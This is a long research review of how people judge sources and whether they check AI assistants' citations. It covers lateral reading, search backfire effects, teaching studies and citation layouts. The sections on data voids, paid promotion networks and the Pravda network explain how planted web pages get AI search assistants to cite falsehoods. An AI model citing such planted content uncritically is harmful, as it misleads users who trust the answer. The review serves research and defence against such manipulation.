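The researchers chose people they expected to do well, and Wineburg described the participants to Stanford News as "the opposite of a random sample". Nearly all Stanford students had been in the top tenth of their school classes, so their failure gives little reason to expect better from the general public. But two of the groups had only ten people each, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that the exact scores and times could easily change in a repeat of the study, and that people may behave differently with a researcher beside them and a time limit.

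Two of the ten historians also left the misleading pages within half a minute and worked out who was behind them, so this skill isn't limited to fact-checkers. The fact-checkers were younger than the historians, at 34 on average compared with 47, and did most of their work on a screen, so practice with the web may account for some of the difference between the groups.

Lateral reading depends on somebody having written about the source. Both misleading sites in the study belonged to organisations that journalists had already exposed, and the trustworthy one belonged to a famous institution. The researchers report no case in which participants had to judge a good but obscure source. AI assistants often cite blogs and social media, and a search for their authors' reputations may turn up nothing.

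### The national assessment of high school students

The same research group, then called the Stanford History Education Group and now the Digital Inquiry Group, tested a much larger and more representative sample between June 2018 and May 2019. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The group gave six tasks to 3,446 students whose demographic profile matched that of US high schools. The students had a live internet connection and answered in their own words.

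In the website task, the students had to judge a site that claimed to "disseminate factual reports" on climate science. The group that ran it had funding from fossil fuel companies. According to the News Literacy Project, a US education non-profit, more than 96% of the answers got the lowest of three ratings, for being wrong or using an irrelevant strategy. Fewer than 2% got the highest. Breakstone and colleagues write that 96% of the students never learned about the fossil fuel connection, but the Digital Inquiry Group says in its own summary that 96% did not consider why the connection might make the site less credible. The researchers were grading written answers, so a few students may have found the connection and not thought it worth mentioning.

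Students failed for much the same reasons as the Stanford undergraduates. They judged the site by its look, its web address, its About page and the amount of information on it. They did somewhat better with a Facebook video presented as showing ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The video had been filmed in Russia, but more than half of the students still accepted it as strong evidence of fraud. Only three of more than 3,000 students traced its source, though a quick search would have been enough.

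These were teenagers who took the test several years before AI answers with links became common. Adults may do better, and so may people with a personal reason to care about the answer. But the success rate was below 2%, and it would have to be much higher before source checks by ordinary users would be reliable.

### Students judging AI answers

The Digital Inquiry Group has since tried something similar with AI in a pilot study, which Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, an opinion article for the newspaper *Education Week*. Students who were using AI to search the internet had to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student said, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask." Another wrote that the response was detailed.

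Wineburg and Ziv suggest that students may be judging AI answers by appearance, as they did websites, probably because the chatbot sounds confident. They give no sample size or scores, so the article doesn't show how common these reactions were. The two students they quote don't mention confidence. Both were impressed by how much the answer covered, which is closer to the reaction of students in the national assessment who trusted a site because it contained so much information.

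In an earlier article, *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) argue against telling students to be wary when an AI answer sounds fishy. One of them asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, the first of the American Revolution. It said an unknown British soldier fired the first shot and two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Only someone who already knew the history would find the answer suspicious. They advise searching the wider web, as fact-checkers do with an unfamiliar site.

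A librarian's account in Information Matters describes an exercise in which students had to determine which citations in a list from ChatGPT were real. Many assumed at first that all of them were, because the names, titles and dates looked convincing. They found the invented ones by searching library databases and Google Scholar. This is one teacher's report, without figures, and it covers only whether a source exists, the easiest of the four checks.

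The most relevant evidence for the source check comes from *Who says that's true?*, a study from the Technion, an Israeli university. It followed 30 people with varied educational backgrounds as they used Google and generative AI to look into everyday questions about science, health and food. With AI, many participants stopped opening and comparing several sources, and instead checked whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it had selected.

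That is a support check, and it is worth doing. But a user who does only this leaves the choice of sources to the assistant, and in CiteTrace, whether a page supported the answer was almost unrelated to whether it was a suitable source. The Technion sample is small, and surveys don't show how common the habit is. Warren and colleagues, for example, asked people how often they "review the sources provided by the AI", which could mean checking either support or suitability.

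### When the assistant has already chosen the sources

Finding out who is behind a page works the same way whether the link came from a search engine or an AI answer. The Digital Inquiry Group still teaches "Who is behind the information?" as the basic question, and Breakstone (2025) puts it beside examples of chatbot use in his presentation *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*. AI-generated pages are a newer reason to ask it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, estimates that about 16% of the sources cited in answers on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. Such a page can have a scholarly tone and a tidy layout even if nobody who knew the subject worked on it, so both are even poorer guides to quality than they were in 2017.

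Once Checker C had learned who ran the College, he could judge every article on its website, but the sources in an AI answer may have a dozen different owners, and learning about one doesn't help a user judge the others. Professional fact-checkers needed 3 minutes 25 seconds to trace minimumwage.com to the PR firm. At that rate, checking the 12.7 citations in an average Claude Sonnet answer in CiteTrace would take about 43 minutes. It would often take less, because most publishers are easier to identify than one that hides who it is and a user can skip the familiar names, but few people will do this for an ordinary question.

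Users can also infer less from a good source when an AI cites it than when they read it directly. On an ordinary website, the organisation that passes the check is responsible for the text. In an AI answer, the model wrote the text, perhaps by combining two pages, and neither publisher has approved it. In CiteTrace, GPT-5's sources were mostly suitable but often did not support what it had written. The user therefore needs to read the relevant passage closely after checking who published it. Fact-checkers save time by reading little. Historians might well be good at judging whether a page supports a particular sentence, but none of the three tasks that Wineburg and McGrew report tested that skill.

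A user also can't investigate the author of the merged text in the usual way. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a listener can consider what a human speaker stands to gain and how often they have been right, and can trace a claim back to whoever made it first. A language model in plain chat, it argues, offers no source to follow up and has no reputation that depends on the particular claim. Links make some of that tracing possible again. A user can also look up an assistant's general record, since researchers publish error rates for the leading models, but an average error rate doesn't show whether a particular sentence is wrong.

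Click restraint is harder to carry over. Checker D could see that the top three results were linked to one side of the lawsuit and choose others. An assistant has already chosen its sources by the time the user sees them, and it usually doesn't show the results it passed over. Mike Caulfield, who devised a widely taught method of checking online information called SIFT, thinks users can regain this choice by specifying the kinds of sources they want. In *Look before you leap*, he asks whether vitamin K helps with eczema. An ordinary search returns a mixture of research, blogs and shops selling skin cream. Caulfield asks the AI for a table of opinions from reputable medical associations and eczema experts, with links, which narrows down the sources before he opens any.

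This probably does produce better links, but Caulfield also suggests asking the AI whether a particular journal is well respected. That isn't the kind of lateral reading that made the fact-checkers successful, because the user is relying on the system that picked the source to judge it. Caulfield's *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* gives the opposite advice. The last step of its draft "SIFT for AI" is to open the links and get out of the language model to check it. He stresses that the draft is untested.

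Following a claim back to its origin has become more useful, because an assistant may link to an article about a study instead of the study itself. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes having a class look into a report that chocolate improves memory. Google's AI Mode linked to a page on Study Finds, a website that summarises research. That page matched the answer, but students had to follow a second link from it to reach the journal article. The article's highlights mentioned flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.

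Users can also still turn to the fact-checkers' other main resource, which is what independent sources say about the claim itself. This way they don't rely on the sources the assistant selected. The user has to open a new tab and search in their own words, because searching with the answer's wording can bring up pages that repeat any mistake in it.

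## When searching for confirmation leads readers wrong

Searching the wider web only helps if reliable pages on the subject exist and the reader finds them. In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that American adults who searched the web to check false news articles became more likely to believe them (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023).

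The five experiments ran between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and, in four of the experiments, sent them to participants within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct. Participants called an article's main claim true, called it false or misleading, or said they could not tell. In two experiments, one group searched before answering and another did not. In the other three, the same people answered, searched and answered again.

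| Experiment | Who was compared | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles | Same people, before and after | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles, months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. New articles on Covid-19 | Same people, before and after | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
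| 5. New articles, Google searches recorded | Searchers and non-searchers | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the first experiment, searching raised the share of false articles that people believed from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed one changed their answer to false.

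Searching also raised belief in true articles, and in experiments 1 and 5 it did so by more than it raised belief in false ones. Searchers in those two experiments became more trusting in general, but no worse at telling true articles from false ones. The results of experiments 2 to 4 are less favorable to searching, but those experiments had no comparison group that answered twice without searching, so part of the change may come from people reconsidering their answers. Searching did not lower belief in false news in any of the five experiments, although that is the reason for recommending it.

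The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the effect was weaker for articles they clearly agreed were false. The largest estimate, 10.7 points, is also less reliable than the others because 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group.

### What the searchers typed and found

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results. Among people searching about a false article, 38% got at least one site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% of people searching about a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from such sites, but not among people who saw only highly rated sites. This fits the idea that bad results mislead people but doesn't prove it, because people's search terms affected which results they saw.

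About 9% of the searches were just the article's headline or web address. For false articles, these searches returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One article warned that Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates were leading to an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, probably because reliable outlets don't use it. Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none.

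Aslett and colleagues told participants to look for evidence about the claim with a keyword search. If participants found none from a source they trusted, they were to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". This differs from the lateral reading of the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study, who skipped results from sources with a stake in the question. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that media literacy courses teach more than searching. Their results are therefore evidence against simply advising people to look something up, but provide little evidence about trained lateral reading.

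Searching doesn't always backfire. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers already doubted the videos, which may have affected what they searched for.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic or search phrase on which few reliable pages exist. Search systems return what there is, so a bad page faces little competition. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, describe five situations that people can exploit:

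- News breaks before reporters have covered it.
- Somebody coins a new term.
- An old term falls out of use, and careful writers stop producing pages about it.
- Two wordings for the same thing lead to separate sets of pages.
- A question assumes a conspiracy that serious sources have never addressed.

The researchers invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a study explaining why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and published one web page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source.

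Where the page was hosted made the most difference. According to the published counts, pages on a website more than six years old turned up in 56% of answers. Pages on new sites turned up in 29% of answers if the researchers had submitted them to Google by hand, and in none if they had not.

Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page contained any warning about it. Sceptical questions produced more warnings than neutral ones (41% compared with 16%), but Guerra and colleagues found no clear evidence that sceptical wording affected whether the page appeared. The 31% applies to questions about topics that no other page discusses. People seldom ask such questions unprompted, but a parent who has just read about a miracle supplement in an online forum might ask one.

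### Pages written for assistants to cite

Companies now sell generative engine optimisation, a service meant to help websites get cited by AI. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that the commercial claims have advanced faster than the evidence. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tested some of the usual advice on 158,099 AI answers to commercial questions. They compared pages from the same website, because popular sites get more citations whatever their pages look like. A page had about 15% more citations for each standard deviation by which its title or best-matching paragraph was closer to the questions people asked. Question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and named authors made no reliable difference.

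Even a good match explained little about which pages ChatGPT cited. All the page features together accounted for 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site, whereas the pages ChatGPT's search retrieved accounted for 32%. This agrees with Guerra and colleagues' finding about hosting. A page's chance of being cited seems to depend mostly on whether it answers a likely question and is somewhere the assistant's search will find it.

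In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that does this for paying clients in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, then used the names of other clients to trace accounts that published in coordination. They examined 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion. Many were ranked lists that put the client first, under a title phrased as a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best. Most clients sold ordinary goods, but health products made up 17% of the promotion for lesser-known brands, and financial services made up 14%.

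The researchers then put such questions to nine Chinese and American assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes any page that named the client, and some of those pages were genuine coverage. Both figures would be lower for shopping questions in general, because Tang and colleagues chose questions the network was targeting.

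Some companies promote themselves more openly, by ranking their own products in lists they publish. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* examined 232,000 AI citations of ranked lists, mostly about software, and found that about 11% were to lists of this kind. Peec AI sells data on how visible brands are in AI answers, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

### Fifty-one references to one brand

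When Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described "one king and four queens", and the king was a client of the network. Of the 98 references behind the answers, 51 had the brand or this ranking in their titles. On the video and article platform Bilibili alone, 107 accounts had published 254 articles with the phrase in the title. A user who opened five or six of the links could easily find that they all agreed.

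The value of that agreement depends on where the opinions came from. Suppose a reviewer who has tested the bikes is twice as likely to put a brand first if it is the best than if it isn't. If three reviewers tested the bikes separately and all put the same brand first, the odds that it is the best would rise eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). Three copies of one review would only double the odds. If the maker paid for the articles, it would have bought the same praise whether or not its bikes were the best, so even 51 of them leave the odds unchanged.

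Some of the 51 pages may be genuine reviews, but the user can't tell from the number of links. An odd phrase that recurs across supposedly separate pages suggests that they share an origin.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Political propaganda can spread in the same way. The Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. Several research groups concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems.

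In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true and one designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of the 450 answers and debunked them in 48.22%.

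These figures don't show that the network caused the errors. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article with false claims, so at least 95 did so without such a link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which may account for some of these. But the network copies its material, so the chatbots could also have found the claims elsewhere.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures from a test of four chatbots with 13 prompts in April 2025. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing what it said. Almost all the references came from prompts about obscure details rather than widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that a lack of reliable pages explains the references better than manipulation does.

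Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones that could evade safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard put debunks in a separate category, but it counted false claims repeated with a caution as misinformation.

The two explanations are compatible. Anyone who wants chatbots to cite their pages will succeed most often on topics that nobody else covers, so finding Pravda links mainly on such topics doesn't show that they got there by accident. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes the suspected tactic as targeting data voids, and Guerra and colleagues later showed that a single planted page can be enough. But Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that few people will see the network's claims in ordinary use.

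It is less clear whether the pages also affect what models learn in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use, up from 37 a year earlier. However, developers filter this material, and the model DFRLab tested was too old to have learned most of it.

### Chatbots against search engines

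Newer results are more encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives from foreign propaganda, with two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, Huo reports. Asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, they pointed out that Russia, not Ukraine, had shelled it.

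The chatbots' lead over search engines is based on how often each failed completely. A chatbot failed completely if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine did if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worst on this measure.

This standard is lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if it returned one good link, even if few readers would have clicked it, and a chatbot could avoid complete failure by including a warning late in its answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and included a warning only in the sixth paragraph.

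NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 narratives, so corrections may have been easier to find than they would be for an obscure supplement. Huo also cites unpublished work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

For a political rumour that is already circulating widely, a chatbot with web search is a reasonable place to start, and better than the summary above the search results. Caulfield told NPR that he now often starts with one himself on unfamiliar subjects. He recommends asking it to look at the evidence again because, in his experience, the second answer is usually better. But NPR scored what the tools displayed, and Aslett and colleagues measured readers' beliefs, so neither study shows which approach leaves people better informed.

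A user's own search is more useful for products, remedies and anything they have heard about from only one place. The search should address a different question from the original one, such as who owns the cited site or whether a regulator has issued a warning. The results can also reveal a data void, a shortage of reliable pages on the topic, that the assistant's answer doesn't show. If the results are only shops and unfamiliar blogs repeating the same odd phrase, the user has found no independent confirmation, however many pages agree.

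## Whether source checking can be taught

A few hours of lessons can teach many students to leave an unfamiliar page and look up who is behind it, as professional fact-checkers do. Fewer then judge the source correctly, and there is little evidence on whether they keep checking once nobody asks them to.

### How many students learn to do it

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested lessons in source checking in a city school district. Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months as part of a compulsory government course. The 271 students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than the 228 who took the usual course. The researchers call their analysis cluster-randomised, which means that whole groups of students, such as classes, are randomly assigned to get the lessons or not.

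One of the lessons, which Wineburg and colleagues published as a sample, teaches students that a source can be more or less reliable than it looks. The Against Malaria Foundation's website looks amateurish, with a .com address, short bullet points and a prominent request for money. Joseph Mercola's Twitter profile looks impressive, presenting him as a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. The teacher first shows what students might conclude from these details, and the students then look up both sources elsewhere. They find that GiveWell, an American organisation that rates charities, considers the foundation highly cost-effective, and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned Mercola in 2005, 2006 and 2011 about illegal health claims.

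The students' test scores doubled by the end of the course, but they still earned only half of the possible points, according to Andrews (2022) in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, a Stanford University article. The average score doesn't show how many students became competent, since it could be the same whether half the class mastered everything or every student learned half the material.

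Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, added four one-hour modules to a nutrition course that 87 undergraduates took in the summer of 2020. The students judged one website before the modules and a different one after them. Both sites disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and received funding from fossil fuel companies. Before the modules, only 3 of the 87 students left the site to look it up, and 2 of those correctly questioned its credibility. Afterwards, 67 left the site and 36 correctly questioned its credibility.

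The success rate therefore rose from 2% (about the same as in the national assessment of high school students) to 41%. With so few students, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The modules also reduced the number of students who mistakenly thought that links made a site more credible, from 21 to 7. This is encouraging because links also make people trust AI answers more.

Breakstone and colleagues had no comparison group, so the students might have improved just from taking a similar test twice. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because a control group in the other college study also took two similar tests and didn't improve. That study, *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), followed 230 first-year students in a civics course. For 136 of them, the course included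 six class sessions and three homework assignments on checking online information. The other 94 took the usual course with the same teachers.

Each test had four problems. To get full marks on a problem, students had to look outside the page and correctly judge how trustworthy it was. The table shows the share of students who got full marks.

| Problem | Taught students, before | Taught students, after | Control group, after |
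|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 2.2% | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 1.5% | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Health or science article | 2.2% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Claim or video from an interest group | 1.5% | 14.2% | 1.2% |

After the course, 61% of the taught students solved at least one of the four problems this way, and the average student solved 1.07. The gain over the control group is very large, but a person who checks sources correctly about a quarter of the time will still accept many bad ones.

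The students did worst on the problem most like a source check, in which they judged either a tweet about gun owners from the campaign group MoveOn or a video about coal technology from the National Mining Association. They did best on news stories, perhaps because others had often already written about them. The scores may be a little too low, because Brodsky and colleagues graded written explanations and would have missed students who searched without mentioning it.

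### Where students still go wrong

Teaching students to leave a page is easier than teaching them to judge what they find. In the nutrition course, 31 of the 67 students who left the climate website to check it still concluded that it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

A search can fail at several points. Training slides for teachers from SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College in Minnesota, list the steps that remain after a student decides to look elsewhere. The student has to choose good search terms, find a credible page about the source, locate the relevant information there, know whether it makes the source more or less credible, and draw a conclusion about the original page. For example, a student who reads that an oil company funds a climate website must also see why that affects the site's credibility.

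Students may also investigate the wrong thing. Overstreet (2025), in *Cultivating networked literacy*, followed ten students through their first year at a science and technology college in Abu Dhabi. One of them, whom he calls Bashira, said that lateral reading had improved her research. Screen recordings show that she did look up sources, but in two of three cases she searched to see whether the author of a company blog post was an expert. Other students did the same. They paid little attention to the company, although its wish to sell something may have affected the post.

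This mistake is especially relevant to AI answers, which often cite company websites, because a well-qualified author can make such a page look independent.

### Skill and habit

These classroom tests mainly measure students' skill at checking a source when they are told to judge it. Breakstone and colleagues even reminded students that they could open a new tab and search. Users of AI assistants get no such prompt when they need it, so they also need a habit of checking.

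Overstreet's study comes closer to measuring habit. He and a colleague asked the students to research an unfamiliar topic and write about it on their own computers, once near the start of the year and once after the second semester. The researchers asked for sources the students considered useful and reliable, but didn't tell them to investigate any. Between the two tasks, the students had lessons on lateral reading in parts of two class meetings, completed research logs and reviewed the techniques in the second semester.

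The number of students who used lateral reading rose from two to four, while the number who relied on weak signs of quality, such as a site's design or address, fell from nine to four. These changes are promising, but with ten students and no comparison group, they could be due to chance or to a year of university. In the second round, seven of the ten still chose some sources for reasons unrelated to credibility, such as relevance or ease of reading, and companies were the type of source they cited most.

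Some students skipped the checks deliberately. One wanted to know what cryptocurrency is and told the interviewer that the source didn't matter for such a simple question. That is a reasonable way to save effort if people can tell which questions are simple. Brodsky and colleagues similarly suggest that their students may have checked only the problems they found interesting or important. If so, the students might do better on a question about their own health than they did on the test.

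Brodsky and colleagues also cite earlier research by Donovan and Rapp in which adults rarely searched for information even when researchers told them they could. Being allowed to search is not enough, and neither is believing that checking is a good idea. Before the civics course, students said they used methods such as checking information against another source somewhere between "sometimes" and "often". Yet only 7% looked outside the page and reached the right conclusion on at least one of the four problems.

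Surveys are a poor way to measure whether training has worked, because students can mean very different things by "verifying". In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students reported verifying what AI produces. Interviews showed that one student went back to the original sources, while another treated agreement between different AI answers as a check, although those answers may share a source.

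### Whether the gains last

The civics students took their final test about two weeks after their last fact-checking class, too soon to show whether they would remember what they had learned. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, provides the best evidence of lasting gains. They studied 2,278 middle and high school students who took CTRL-F, a Canadian course in checking online information. The researchers could compare 316 of these students with 287 who had the same teachers but did not take the course. The students who took the course used lateral reading more than the comparison group, and the 994 CTRL-F students who took a later test had kept their gains.

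CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, the programme's own summary, reports that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% of the time about six weeks after it ended. These figures measure only use of the method, and the results from the nutrition course show that many people can use it and still reach the wrong conclusion. But the programme also reports that reasoning improved, with the share of answers that mentioned meaningful information about the context rising from 9% to 50%.

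Fewer than half of the students took the later test, and their classes may have been the more committed ones. The test also required them to evaluate something, so it shows that they remembered the skill for six weeks but is little evidence of whether they used it at home. Six weeks is short compared with the years students will spend using AI assistants after they leave school.

Other research is less encouraging. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which the benefits of media literacy lessons faded without reinforcement. It also cites an hour-long, in-person course in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. The length of the teaching may explain part of the difference, since the successful school and college courses gave students several sessions and repeated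 practice. In the civics course, students who attempted more homework did better, although they may already have been more diligent.

### Training students to question AI answers

A course on AI can make students less willing to accept a chatbot's answer even if it doesn't teach them to check the sources. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models write text and why they make mistakes, and students practised improving their questions and judging the replies. Two days later, 116 students used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

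For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to put to the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Students from the workshop used 51.5% of these poor questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They were also better at recognising inadequate answers. Their final work was only slightly better, scoring 11.4 out of 20 compared with the control group's 10.3.

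The timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker students, their absence could have made the workshop group look better. The differences in behaviour are large enough to suggest that the workshop had some effect, but the small difference in final scores is much weaker evidence.

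More importantly, the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. Asking the chatbot another question can fix an incomplete answer, but it leaves the user dependent on the same system. Clerc and colleagues also cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short AI literacy course did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

### Learning from an AI that does the checking

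People might also learn to check information by watching an AI do it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this at MIT with 67 adults from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person took part in three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. They first judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

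Accuracy on the items people discussed with the chatbot rose by an average of 21 percentage points, and people who had started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But they didn't learn to do better alone. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The whole decline came from fake items, which people increasingly took for real.

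MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes this as a fall of 15 points from before the study started. The figure compares two tests that people took just after using the chatbot. The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and scores on them fell by only 6.8 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The study gives good reason to doubt that the chatbot taught people much, but it can't distinguish between no change and a serious loss of skill.

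The study also can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Every participant used it, so there was no comparison group that took similar tests for four weeks without it. Participants may have become bored or tired, or the later fakes may have been harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison group would help and that fatigue may have played a part. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

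The chatbot in this study was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong. Agreeing with it was therefore sensible, and participants had little reason to practise checking it. They were also judging news pictures, many of them AI-generated, so a decline in their accuracy doesn't show that they became worse at reading a cited page or finding out who published it.

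Rani and colleagues suggest that an AI could teach better by asking questions than by giving answers. In their study, people judged fake items more accurately on their own after conversations in which the AI asked more guiding questions. This evidence is weak because the researchers looked at many features of the conversations, and one could easily be associated with accuracy by chance.

Jaidka and colleagues tested the idea more directly, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The falsehoods were genuine photographs with misleading captions. One showed a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio for the US president, with a caption about more than 200,000 Amish people registering to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get no correction, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. Before giving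 its verdict, the chatbot asked them to compare the picture with the caption, consider the evidence and check the source.

People who had the conversation became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Links alone had no detectable effect on accuracy, though all three kinds of correction made people a little less willing to share false claims. A week later, without help, none of the corrected groups did measurably better than the control group.

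Jaidka and colleagues also argue that the chatbot left people worse off. Across the three countries, its users' performance fell relative to the control group's, but the difference could be due to chance. The larger declines in India and Singapore appeared only in some comparisons, and the US data showed no consistent pattern. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the small benefit disappeared within a week, even though the chatbot had taken people through the steps of a check.

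## Whether interface design and checking software help

Teaching people to check sources takes hours, and the benefit may not last. Companies could instead display sources in a way that makes checking easier, or add software that does some of the checking.

### Four ways of showing a source

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, randomly assigned 372 people in the United States to four versions of an AI research assistant. Every version put numbered markers in the text and provided a card for each source with its title, its website and a short excerpt. The versions differed in where the reader found the cards:

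- In the collapsible list, the cards were hidden behind a "Used Sources" button above the answer.
- With hover cards, a card appeared when the mouse rested on a marker.
- In the footer, all the cards were on display below the answer.
- In the aligned sidebar, each card stood next to the sentence that cited it and stayed in line as the reader scrolled.

Participants used the assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. They first had to watch a video about opening the sources, and they couldn't submit the essay until they had sent the assistant at least four messages and cited at least four sources. The experiment therefore measures how people use sources when they have to, and can't show how often they would check them unprompted.

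| Layout | Times the mouse rested on a card | Times a participant read a source | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

These averages cover the whole task, in which the assistant gave each person about 26 citations. Participants in every group mostly skimmed the cards and opened less than one full source per message.

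Users read the most with the layout that displayed the least information. He and Liu suggest that people who make the effort to open something are more committed to reading it. Another possible explanation is that clicking a marker was the quickest way to find out what it referred to, while the excerpt was enough in the other layouts. A preview helps someone who would otherwise have looked at nothing, but a short excerpt can easily leave out the qualifier or the list of excluded patients that a reader of the full page might notice.

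The sidebar helped most when there were many citations. An AI model scored the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined several sources. As the number of citations rose, the sidebar group did better relative to the group with the collapsible list. He and Liu describe the sidebar as an external working memory: the sources stay in view beside the sentences they belong to, so the reader doesn't have to remember them or scroll back. With few citations the sidebar did worse, perhaps because readers had to divide their attention between two columns and gained little from it. For the overall score, the published estimates give:

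sidebar's advantage over the collapsible list = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations

The sidebar therefore does better than the list above about 18 citations, although rounding in the estimates means the true number could be anywhere from 14 to 24. This result is less certain than a direct comparison of the four layouts. People who asked more questions saw more citations, so the sidebar may suit diligent users rather than answers with many citations. The experiment also didn't measure whether people caught errors, and good essays aren't evidence that they did.

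### Coaching that took the place of checking

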